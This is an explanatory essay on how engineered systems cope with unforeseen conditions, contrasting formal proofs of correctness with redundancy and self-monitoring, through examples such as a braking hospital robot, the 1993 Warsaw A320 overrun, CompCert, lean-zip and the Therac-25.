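# Robustness to Unforeseen Conditions: Redundancy, Self-Monitoring and Layered Abstraction versus Formal Correctness

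## What do "correct", "robust" and "brittle" mean for a system?

Robustness to unforeseen conditions is the ability of an engineered system to keep behaving acceptably in situations its designers never considered. Engineers want it in aircraft, operating systems and robots, but they disagree about how to get it. In one tradition, they specify exactly what a system must do and then prove mathematically that it does so. In a rival tradition, inspired by biology, they rely on spare capacity, several ways of doing the same job, and machinery that detects and repairs damage. The computer scientist Gerald Jay Sussman (2007) defends the rival view in *Building Robust Systems*, arguing that a general demand for proof makes systems more brittle, although he calls proofs essential for critical components. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions of a few terms.

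### Specification, proof and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, and its environment as those other things, which include hardware, software, people and the physical world. A *specification* states what the system must do. It is formal if it is written in a mathematical language, which leaves no room for two readings. A system is *correct* if it agrees with its specification, and *formal verification* means proving that agreement, usually with a proof that a computer has checked step by step. A correct system may still not do what people want, because its specification may not capture what they want.

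Three more words, *fault*, *error* and *failure*, describe how a system goes wrong. Suppose a wire works loose in the speed sensor of a delivery robot. The loose wire is a fault. The program now holds a speed of 1 m/s in memory while the robot rolls at 2 m/s, and that wrong internal state is an error. The robot brakes late and hits a trolley. This wrong behaviour, which users can see, is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that a fault can lie dormant for a long time, and that many errors never reach the outside of the system. They also count it as a failure when a machine meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe the job.

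### The basic relation: S, E and R

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the clearest account of how a machine can satisfy its specification and still do harm. He separates three descriptions. The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The specification S covers only what happens at the boundary between machine and world, such as sensor readings and motor commands. The environment assertions E describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does, and when a proof rests on them they are its *environment assumptions*. The design is sound if

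E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world. Zave, who developed the scheme with Jackson, traces its mature form to their joint paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997).

Take a robot that delivers meals in a hospital. R is that the robot, once it begins to brake for a wall, stops within 0.5 m. S is that the program keeps the speed at or below 2 m/s and commands full braking as soon as the range sensor reports a wall 0.5 m ahead. E includes a level floor, a truthful sensor, working brakes and a coefficient of friction μ of at least 0.6. (The coefficient is the greatest grip force divided by the robot's weight.)

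Friction can slow the robot at a rate of at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². A body that slows at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the braking distance is v²/(2μg). With v = 2 m/s and μ = 0.6, this is 0.34 m. A floor with more grip shortens the distance, so R holds on every floor that E allows, with at least 0.16 m to spare.

Then a cleaner mops the corridor, and μ drops to 0.2. The braking distance is now 1.02 m, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The program is still correct, since it sent the right command at the right moment. The theorem also still holds, because it covers only floors with μ of at least 0.6.

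*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a broad class of controllers avoids collisions. In its model, a robot moving at speed v with braking deceleration b has a braking distance of v²/(2b). The bounds are left as symbols, so one proof covers every robot whose numbers fit. The proofs also allow for imprecise sensors and brakes. But the paper cautions that they apply only if the robot fits the model, and that verification cannot show whether the model is realistic.

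Their work also shows how much the meaning of "correct" depends on the chosen requirement. They define "passive safety" to mean that the robot never runs into anything while it is moving. A robot can satisfy that and still stop in front of an oncoming vehicle that has no room to brake. So they also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves other vehicles enough room to avoid it. Each robot is correct by its own specification, but most people would want only the second kind in a corridor.

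A false environment assumption has contributed to deaths. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, retells Jackson's example of reverse thrust, which helps an airliner slow down after landing but is dangerous in the air. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time. Software cannot sense this condition directly, so in Easterbrook's version the designers have it check whether the wheels are turning, and assume that they turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. He cites a Lufthansa flight that landed in Warsaw in September 1993 as a case where this assumption was false.

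The official accident report, available online in a University of Bielefeld transcription (1996), gives a more complicated account. On that Airbus A320, the reversers depended on the shock absorbers and not on the wheels, and would deploy only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the struts of both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that kill lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The right gear touched down 770 m along the runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, and until then neither device worked and the crew could not override the lock. With 1,275 m of wet runway left, the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and two people died. The locked devices were only part of the cause. The aircraft had been serviceable, but the crew had added speed because of reported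 windshear, they landed with a strong tailwind, and the tyres slid on a film of water. Still, the logic that kept the reversers shut worked as designed. It used compression of both struts as the test for being on the ground, and in this landing the aircraft was on the ground before both struts were compressed.

### Robust and brittle

Sussman reserves the word *robust* for systems that behave acceptably over "a larger class of situations than was anticipated by their designers". Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, quotes a 1985 definition that comes close to Sussman's, under which a robust computer still delivers its service in conditions beyond its normal domain of operation. Laprie calls this resilience, and keeps "robustness" for systems that withstand faults coming from outside. In machine learning the word often has a still narrower meaning. *The Role of Environmental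 Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* (Kang, 2021) describes one common usage, in which an image classifier is robust if small changes to the pixels leave its answer the same. Testers usually choose those changes beforehand, so a classifier can pass and still not be robust in Sussman's sense.

*Brittle* has a design-time meaning and a run-time meaning. Sussman's complaint is mainly about design, where a small change in the problem forces a large change in the software, and engineers eventually throw the program away and write another. The run-time meaning comes from the safety researcher David Woods. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) records his usage, in which a brittle system collapses suddenly when a disturbance pushes it past a threshold, whereas a better one would stretch to meet the new circumstances. *Brittle System Analysis* (1999) borrows the contrast between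 brittle and ductile materials and compares two performance curves. The brittle system performs better within its limits, but its performance drops sharply outside them, while the more ductile system starts lower and declines more gradually. Which is preferable depends on how often conditions exceed the limits. Both meanings fit the definition of brittleness as the tendency of a small change in conditions to cause a disproportionate failure.

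Whether the delivery robot is brittle turns out to depend on what one measures. The same formulas give the outcome for a wall 0.5 m away on progressively worse floors:

| Friction μ | Braking distance | Speed at the wall | Energy of motion left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.34 m | stops in time | none |
| 0.5 | 0.41 m | stops in time | none |
| 0.4 | 0.51 m | 0.28 m/s | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 1.03 m/s | 26% |
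| 0.2 | 1.02 m | 1.43 m/s | 51% |

If an engineer records only whether the robot hit the wall, its performance appears to change abruptly just above μ = 0.4. Recording the collision energy shows that the change is gradual, and that near this threshold the robot barely nudges the wall. The Warsaw reversers did change abruptly. They supplied no braking when only one strut was compressed, where a graded rule might have supplied some.

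The table also shows that the robot stops in time slightly outside the conditions its proof covers. At μ = 0.5 the floor violates the proof's assumption, but the robot still stops in time. A machine can also be robust without being correct. A second robot might brake a twentieth of a second later than S requires, but detect wheel slip and slow to 1.2 m/s on wet floors. It would never reach the wall, even though it violated S every day.

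### Three kinds of unforeseen condition

Surprises reach a system by different routes, and the letters S, E and R help to keep them apart.

A part may break, so that the machine no longer does what S requires although the program is unchanged. If the robot loses half its braking force, it needs 0.68 m to stop even on a dry floor. Sussman's example is an aircraft damaged in a way its designer did not foresee, which we would still want the autopilot to try to fly.

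Or the surroundings may fall outside E, as on the mopped floor. Every part works, and R fails because the world is different.

People may also change R, the requirement. Say the hospital decides that the robot should carry soup in open bowls. The robot still stops within half a metre as reliably as before, but it decelerates at more than half the acceleration of gravity, so the soup spills. The machine and the floor are the same, but stopping within half a metre is no longer the requirement that matters.

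Laprie sorts changes in much the same way, as technological, environmental and functional. He also classifies them separately as foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen. A wet floor in a hospital is foreseeable. Designers sometimes leave such things out on purpose because, as Easterbrook notes, an assumption they know to be false in some settings can simplify the design, though it restricts where people should use the system. Kang argues that no practical system will withstand every deviation. For example, he considers it unrealistic to expect a self-driving car to cope with another vehicle that deliberately tries to crash into it. A fair test of robustness should distinguish risks that the designers considered and chose not to handle from risks they never considered.

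Still, there are some conditions that nobody foresees. Easterbrook, half joking, wonders about mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel compartments and exercise on the wheels in flight. The general reason, according to Jackson, is that a statement about the physical world may have "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases".

The boundaries between the three kinds also depend on the point of view. A worn brake is a false assumption in E to a programmer who takes the brakes as given, but a broken part to the hospital that bought the robot. At Warsaw, considerable tyre wear and standing water acted together, so the accident can't usefully be assigned to just one of these two kinds.

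### Can anyone measure robustness to the unforeseen?

Erica Jen's Santa Fe Institute paper *Stable or Robust? What's the Difference?* (2002) treats robustness as the persistence of some feature of a system under perturbations. Jen argues that it makes no sense to call a system robust until one has named both the feature and the perturbations. "The robot stops in time when friction falls to 0.5" names a feature (stopping in time) and a perturbation (the drop in friction), while "the robot is robust" has no content on its own. This argument is hard to fault, but it is also hard to reconcile with Sussman's definition. Unanticipated perturbations cannot be named in advance, so a claim of robustness to them seems empty.

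Several approaches partly solve this problem. One is to specify only what counts as acceptable and use analysis to find which perturbations the system can tolerate. Kang writes a changed environment as E′ and asks for which changes R still follows from S. For the robot at 2 m/s, the answer is any floor with μ of at least 0.41. This condition covers spilled oil, polished marble and wet leaves even if nobody thought of them. Kang and colleagues built a tool that automatically computes the set of tolerable changes for systems and environments that engineers can describe as a finite list of states and steps. The analysis can only find perturbations that the model can represent, so a calculation about friction will never reveal a glass wall that the range sensor cannot detect.

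Sussman offers a looser criterion, which he calls a topological metaphor. The inputs a part can handle should form an "open set" around the inputs it will meet in use, so that there is some margin in every direction. The designer doesn't have to name particular disturbances, but the margin can be arbitrarily small. The robot has a margin, down to 0.41, but the wet floor lies well beyond it. The criterion is useful only if someone also specifies how wide the margin should be and on what scale to measure it.

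The most practical answer is to define "unforeseen" as unforeseen by the designers. One team specifies the acceptable behaviour and builds the system, and another team chooses the disturbances and keeps them secret until the test. The disturbances are then listed, as Jen requires, but unknown to the designers, as Sussman requires. Fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or malformed inputs, and chaos testing, which deliberately breaks parts of a running service, come close to this arrangement. Their results hold only for the disturbances that the testers thought of or their generator produced. Once the designers have studied a failure and fixed it, the disturbance that caused it is no longer unforeseen, and repeating the test checks only whether they remember it.

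The critics of mandatory proof propose four remedies. Redundancy would give the hospital robot more braking capacity than it normally needs, preferably including a second brake that works on a different principle. Error recovery would let its program discard a corrupted internal state and continue from a sound one, where an ordinary program might halt or crash. With self-monitoring, the robot would compare its expected and actual deceleration, and slow down after the first skid. With layered abstraction, the route planner would request only a stop within a given distance and leave the method to a lower level, so engineers could replace the brakes without rewriting the planner.

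## What does a proof of correctness guarantee, and where does it stop?

Testing shows how a program behaves on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof of correctness covers every input within the scope of its theorem, including unforeseen ones. This guarantee is strong, but it has four limits. The specification may omit something people wanted. Parts of the program may be unproved. The trusted base, meaning the compiler, runtime, hardware and proof checker that the proof takes for granted, may contain a fault. The assumptions about the environment may be false, as they were when the hospital robot encountered a wet floor.

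### From theorem to checked proof

A toy compressor is enough to show how an engineer gets from a theorem about a program to a proof that a computer has checked. The compressor replaces each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes a3 b1, and a decompressor expands the pairs again. The theorem is that for every string s,

decompress(compress(s)) = s

There are infinitely many strings, so testing each one can't prove the theorem. The proof uses induction, showing that if the theorem holds for strings of one length, it also holds for strings one letter longer. Suppose the compressor sets aside the first letter, compresses the rest, and then adds the letter back. If the compressed rest begins with the same letter, the compressor raises that letter's count by one. Otherwise it puts a new pair with a count of one in front. If the decompressor can recover the rest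 correctly, then in both cases it outputs the first letter followed by the rest, which is the original string. The theorem holds for the empty string, so it also holds for strings of one letter, then two, and so on for every length.

An engineer writes a proof of correctness in a formal language, where every step must follow one of a small set of rules, and a checker then verifies each step. The checker should reject a wrong proof no matter who wrote it or why, although checkers can have flaws of their own. In Lean, a programming language that is also a tool for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Slides from a June 2026 talk on Lean list several kernels that different people wrote in different languages, so that a disagreement between them exposes a fault.

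A full-sized example is lean-zip, a version in Lean of the widely used C compression library zlib. AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs in early 2026, under the direction of the Lean developer Kim Morrison. With the names shortened, one of its main theorems is that for every data and level,

if size(data) < 1024 × 1024 × 1024, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

Here "level" is the setting that trades speed for smaller files, and "ok" means the decompressor reports success. If you compress any file under one gigabyte at any setting and then decompress the result, you will get the original back, byte for byte. The number of different files this covers has about 2.6 billion digits. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of personal notes partly compiled by an AI, explains the size limit as a guard against "zip bombs", tiny files that expand until they fill a computer's memory.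 In a later version of the theorem, the caller chooses the limit.

### What the specification leaves out

Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be sorted, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and any proof checker will accept it. To rule this program out, the engineer must also specify that the output contains the same items as the input, each appearing as many times as it does in the input.

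The lean-zip theorem has a similar gap, because it does not guarantee that the program makes files smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip itself does compress files, and it also passed zlib's test suite.

Patching a specification can take several attempts. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, it answers 1 and 14, which is correct but useless. The programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 is still correct.

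Experts make such omissions in serious software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, a verified library that keeps identical copies of a service running on several machines. When a network loses a reply, the client sends its request again, and the service should still carry it out only once. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code met this requirement, but its specification left it out. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not count this protection as part of the property they were proving. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking a program on purpose to test its specification, which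 is probably incomplete if the proof still succeeds.

People might also catch these holes by reading the specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL* (2023) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 people, some from formal methods research groups. Each participant learned a game of capture the flag on a grid, then judged 30 specifications in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "between steps 0 and 20, stay out of this square". They checked by eye whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game, or, in the notation of the robot example, whether R follows from E and S. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

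On average, participants got 45% of their answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50%. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants also tended to judge specifications valid. When a specification allowed a loss, they missed the problem more often than they caught it, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped after finding one winning plan.

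The experiment's task was new to everyone, only 13 participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods, and even specialists seldom check specifications by hand, so Siu and colleagues don't apply their percentages to the validation of real robots. But the specifications were also easy by professional standards, with 17 to 49 symbols each. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023), the laboratory's own account, quotes Siu as calling them "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". A computer could have answered every question in this experiment because the game has exact rules, but it is much less help when nobody has written the goal down.

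### Code without a proof, and the base underneath

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip. A programmer deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation because the AI system Claude might have given up early if it had learned that the code was verified. The programmer also removed an optional link to the original C library, then asked Claude to find faults in what was left. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times. The fuzzers targeted six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the unpacking of archives. Claude also used tools that detect misuse of memory, and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on past attacks on zlib.

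It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find a way to crash the part that unpacks ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) was enough to crash the program. An attacker could use this to deny service to other users. The ordinary unzip tool checks the recorded size first.

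The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It keeps the total as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them, which can overwrite neighbouring memory. This buffer overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. Proofs about lean-zip could not have revealed it, because they all assume that the runtime works.

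Some of the credit for the clean result belongs to Lean rather than to the proof. As Claude remarked in its report, Lean's type system rules out many memory faults before anyone proves a theorem. The study had no unproved Lean program for comparison, so it can't show how much the proof added. Fuzzers of this kind also mainly detect crashes, so they could easily miss a file that came back with one wrong byte, an error the theorem rules out.

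Tests of C compilers give a better comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one legal meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code. The tested compilers included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

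CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, which had no proof. In one case it treated −1 as greater than 1, and Yang and colleagues found five more bugs like it. Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert put in −44,432, which does not fit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the mistake. In the middle stages, where compilers optimise code, the researchers had found 49 bugs in the compiler GCC and 75 in LLVM, but they found none in CompCert after about six years of processor time. The comparison isn't quite fair because GCC and LLVM are much larger, but size alone doesn't explain so big a difference. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front-end code that had failed.

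The bugs found in the 2017 study of distributed systems followed the same pattern. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that coordinate the machines, although these are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the disk and the network. In Verdi, for example, this code erased the old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost data. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, although the systems were meant to survive crashes. Of the remaining five bugs, two were in specifications and three were in the tools that run the proofs.

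One of those crashes started in code that Verdi had generated from its proved part. When a recovering machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading machine ran out of stack memory while listing the missed requests. The proof did not cover memory use, so it could not rule out this crash. The systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified systems fail. Still, as in CompCert and lean-zip, the bugs were mostly at the border between proved code and everything else.

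*Why Lean?* goes too far in describing this as close to a conservation law, in which verifying one layer only moves the vulnerabilities to the next. CompCert's developer shrank the unproved area, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components of the three distributed systems, had no shim-layer bugs.

### When the model is wrong about the world

Two of the bugs in Chapar happened because its code assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once, but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The developers could have looked up how the protocol behaves, but other assumptions are much harder to notice.

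On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the report doubted it because the system was new, relations were fairly calm, and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted.

Smith uses the Thule incident to explain why a proof would not have helped. A program's designers begin with a model, a simplified description of the part of the world they care about. They write the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the two agree, but it does not compare the model with the world. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". At Thule, the model included missiles but not the moon. If the designers had written a formal specification from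 the same model, they would probably have left the moon out, and the proof would still have succeeded.

A model can be made more complete only up to a point. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator by specifying its temperature range, power limit, price and volume. A buyer also expects that it won't weigh a ton or fling objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door, but no buyer would write all this down. A human supplier infers these expectations from common sense, which a program lacks.

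This argument is sound, but it also applies to simulation and human reasoning. Both rely on models, as Smith himself says of simulation. His preferred safeguard is experience with the system in real use, but nobody wants to gain that experience with a missile-warning system. Proof has an advantage over testing here because engineers must write down the assumptions a proof uses, although they can't write down assumptions they don't know they are making. Anyone can read that the hospital robot needs a floor with μ of at least 0.6 and object that mopping could make the floor too slippery. If the robot had only passed tests on dry floors, its dependence on grip might not be written down anywhere.

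The safety engineer Nancy Leveson asserts that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a passage quoted by egdaylight, a blogger who writes about the history of programming. The bug counts from CompCert and the distributed systems can't confirm or refute her claim, because researchers found those bugs by searching code and nobody was hurt. If she is right, proving that programs meet their specifications will prevent many bugs but relatively few accidents.

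### Who reads the proofs, and who pays for them

The best-known early attack on verification concerned trust. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, found new versions and used the result, not because a chain of logic leads to it. Even then they can be wrong for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. The paper argues that proofs about programs can never earn the same trust because nobody will read them. They are long and dull, and each applies to a single program that will soon change. The paper also predicts that automatic verifiers will never report a real program as "VERIFIED."

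That prediction failed because a machine can check a proof however long or tedious it is, and can check it again after every change to the program. Trust then rests on the checker's kernel, which is widely used and small enough for people to study. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, later credited it with some excellent observations but objected that it offered only a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a wildly unrealistic kind of verification that only naive supporters defended.

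One of its arguments still holds up. People's wishes are informal and a theorem is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too, and no proof checker can inspect it. *Why Lean?* relays an estimate that people who trust Lean and its mathematical library can leave 95% to 99% of a body of proofs unread. The rest is mostly definitions and theorem statements, which people still have to judge for themselves. The Lincoln Laboratory participants did badly at a very similar task.

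The other historical obstacle was the effort required. De Millo and colleagues thought a fanatic might spend two or three years verifying one significant piece of software, if it never changed in the meantime. As recently as 2025, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* described full proof as worth the effort for critical security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may access what. Elsewhere the company relied mostly on methods that take less effort, including automated exploration of designs, fuzzing and monitoring.

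AI has quickly reduced the work of proving software correct. According to *Why Lean?*, lean-zip took about two months and 660 working sessions with an AI. Proving still took more work than programming. The AI wrote the decompressor in 4 sessions but needed 25 to prove it correct, and the compressor and the complete round-trip proof took about 80 more. In a larger project described in the slides on Lean, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the part of a compiler that stops programs in the language Move from misusing references to data. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, about a quarter of the estimated five to six months without AI. Nobody did the job without AI to check that estimate, and Sergey still had to supply the new ideas. One of the Microsoft engineers using Lean to verify a cryptographic library says they are verifying code faster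 than they can write it.

These figures all come from the first half of 2026, and the models have improved since, so a similar proof probably costs less by the end of the year. The cost of writing a good specification has not obviously fallen as far. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification. It proposes that the industry build shared specifications for basic components such as processors, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, and estimates that eight to ten of them would take 100 to 120 person-years. An AI can also draft a specification, but if the same AI then writes the program and the proof, both will repeat any misunderstanding in the draft, so all three will agree despite the error.

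Proofs that take little effort to produce may make one of the 1979 objections more pressing. De Millo and colleagues noticed that designers who believe a program is provably correct tend to remove the safeguards they added when they were less sure. They called this the "Titanic effect", because any failure that does occur is massive and uncontrolled. Their example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers expected every Euclid program to be proved correct, so they made no special provision for handling run-time errors. If a hardware fault produced a value that the proof had ruled out, the program would have no prepared way to respond.

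## Does demanding proof make systems brittle?

De Millo and colleagues feared that designers would remove safeguards once they had a proof. Sussman's objection concerns an earlier stage, when designers who know they must prove everything decide what to build. Sussman asserts that this discipline "enhances the brittleness of systems". His argument takes only a few paragraphs and rests on five premises:

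1. People use systems in conditions that the designers did not consider.
2. It is usually harder to prove general properties of general mechanisms than special properties of special mechanisms in restricted circumstances.
3. A rule that engineers must prove everything therefore encourages them to make each part as specialised as possible.
4. Specialised parts fail when conditions change.
5. The rule also forbids people to use a method outside its proven domain, even when it might help.

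Sussman opposes the rule but values proofs, which he calls "wonderful when available". He considers them essential for some critical parts, such as garbage collectors, which reclaim memory that programs no longer need. He concedes that nobody can be sure a system will work correctly in a setting it was not designed for. He also admits an exception to premise 2, because sometimes the best way to attack a problem is to generalise it until the proof becomes simple.

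His example for premise 5 is a damaged aircraft that an autopilot should still try to fly. If the autopilot may act only where a proof covers it, it must switch off just when the aircraft is hardest to fly. The example is hypothetical, although engineers have flight-tested controllers of this kind. The argument is persuasive only if the autopilot's attempt is likely to go better than whatever happens when it switches off.

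Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Cleaners mop floors, and the moon rose over Thule. The other four premises need more testing.

### Code for numbers, applied to matrices

One technique that Sussman recommends applies premises 2 and 5. In some programming languages, a programmer can define what addition and multiplication mean for new kinds of data, so that old programs written for numbers will run on things their authors never considered. For example, a numerical program given algebraic symbols in place of numbers returns the formula it is computing, which helps programmers find mistakes. But Sussman warns that a program that relies on xy = yx will go wrong if someone gives it matrices.

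A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the product of two matrices can depend on their order. Suppose a program calculates (x + y)² with the school formula x² + 2xy + y². Let x be the two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right and zeros elsewhere, and let y have its only 1 in the bottom left. Then x² and y² are both zero, xy has a single 1 in the top left, and yx has a single 1 in the bottom right. The correct answer is x² + xy + yx + y², which has a 1 in each of those two corners. The program returns a 2 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, without warning.

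Another old program might calculate x⁸ by squaring three times, which takes three multiplications instead of seven. This shortcut relies only on the law (xy)z = x(yz). Matrices obey that law, so the program works for them even if its author thought only of numbers. A correctness proof that uses only this law covers every kind of data that obeys it, including kinds nobody has invented yet, and is no harder than a proof for numbers alone. The proof of the school formula, by contrast, needs xy = yx, so a reader can see that the formula does not extend to matrices.

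Ordinary computer arithmetic is a better example for Sussman. A computer rounds the results of most calculations with fractions, so (xy)z and x(yz) can differ in the last digit, and the proof about repeated squaring no longer applies exactly. Under a strict rule, nobody could use the program on rounded numbers until someone had proved a limit on the rounding error, which is harder to do. In the meantime, people would have to do without a program whose answers are accurate enough for most purposes.

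Sussman would let people use a method outside its proven domain "on a tight leash". For the school formula, this could mean checking that xy equals yx for the two matrices. If the products are equal, the formula is right for that pair. Otherwise, the program can stop without giving an answer. When there is no such check, Sussman weighs the risk of a wrong answer against the harm of not trying the program in an emergency. That is reasonable when somebody can recognise a wrong answer, but a wrong matrix is hard to tell from a right one.

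### How narrow does a proved program have to be?

Premise 3 is a claim about how engineers behave, and Sussman gives no measurements to support it. It also leaves out another way to make a proof easier, which is to keep the mechanism general and prove less about it. An engineer might prove only that the hospital robot never drives too fast to stop in time, and leave its routes and schedule unproved so that other people can change them freely. The drawback is that a robot that never moves also satisfies this specification. An autopilot cannot even keep its aircraft safe by doing nothing, because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

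Engineers can also prove a program correct for harsher conditions. In the scheme E, S ⊢ R, each assumption they remove from E makes the theorem cover more situations. Kang points out that designers of distributed systems already treat crashed machines and slow networks as normal, and that most successful systems use protocols that tolerate them, such as Paxos and Raft. Some assumptions can't be removed, since no program can stop a robot on a floor without friction. A theorem may therefore be narrow because of the machine's physical limits, not because the designer wanted an easy proof.

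The pressure to specialise also depends on how much work proofs take. AI has reduced that work, even for theorems as general as lean-zip's, so designers have less reason to build narrow parts just to make the proofs manageable.

A proof can protect against attacks that nobody listed. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala (2026) considers an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification requires only that every output be positive, and does not mention security. If an attacker could send the service a message that made it run the attacker's code, the attacker could make it return zero. But the proof shows that no input leads to an output of zero, so no such message exists. The argument works for any method of injecting code, including methods not yet invented, because it depends only on what the attacker could do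 afterwards.

This is a good answer to the idea that proofs prepare a system only for the expected, but it covers less than it may seem. The lax specification would still allow a flaw that let an attacker swap one positive number for another. Chlipala mentions that designers can overlook whole aspects of a specification, such as secrets that leak through a program's response time. His reassurance about learned components applies only to those that are implementation details. The theorem also assumes a sound trusted base, which lean-zip did not have. Damage to an aircraft poses a different problem, because the autopilot's program would still be intact but its description of the aircraft would be false.

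### Calculating what a design tolerates

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, a group that includes Kang, extended his calculation of which changes in E a design tolerates. In their version, a deviation d is a set of extra steps between the environment's states, things that were not supposed to happen but might. The robustness of a design is then the collection of all the largest sets d for which

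E + d, S ⊢ R

Their main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose overdoses killed several patients. In E, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. R holds if the machine never fires an X-ray beam unless a part called the flattener is in place. Without it, the patient receives a dangerously concentrated beam. The researchers also modelled the older Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks that blocked X-rays until the flattener was in position.

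A standard automatic check of every reachable state showed that both machines satisfied R in E. The robustness calculation showed that only the Therac-20 tolerates a sequence in which a nurse types "e" by mistake, presses the up arrow to go back, types "x", and then fires before the flattener has moved into place. The researchers then changed the model of the Therac-25 so that its terminal ignored all keys after "beam ready" until the turntable carrying the flattener had finished rotating. The tool calculated that the repaired design was exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

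This result supports both sides. A lethal machine would have been proved safe if the proof had assumed perfect nurses, as Sussman would expect. Yet a further mathematical analysis found the weakness and confirmed that a repair in software alone was enough. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they built their models from a published account of the accidents. The tool could also find the fatal sequence only because the model included the arrow key.

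The calculation becomes enormous even for small systems. A machine that feeds parts into a buffer with room for one has 6 states and 3 actions. That allows 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 possible steps, of which 7 are normal. Any subset of the other 101 steps is a possible deviation, so there are 2¹⁰¹ possible deviations, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Most make no physical sense, such as those in which the machine produces parts from nothing.

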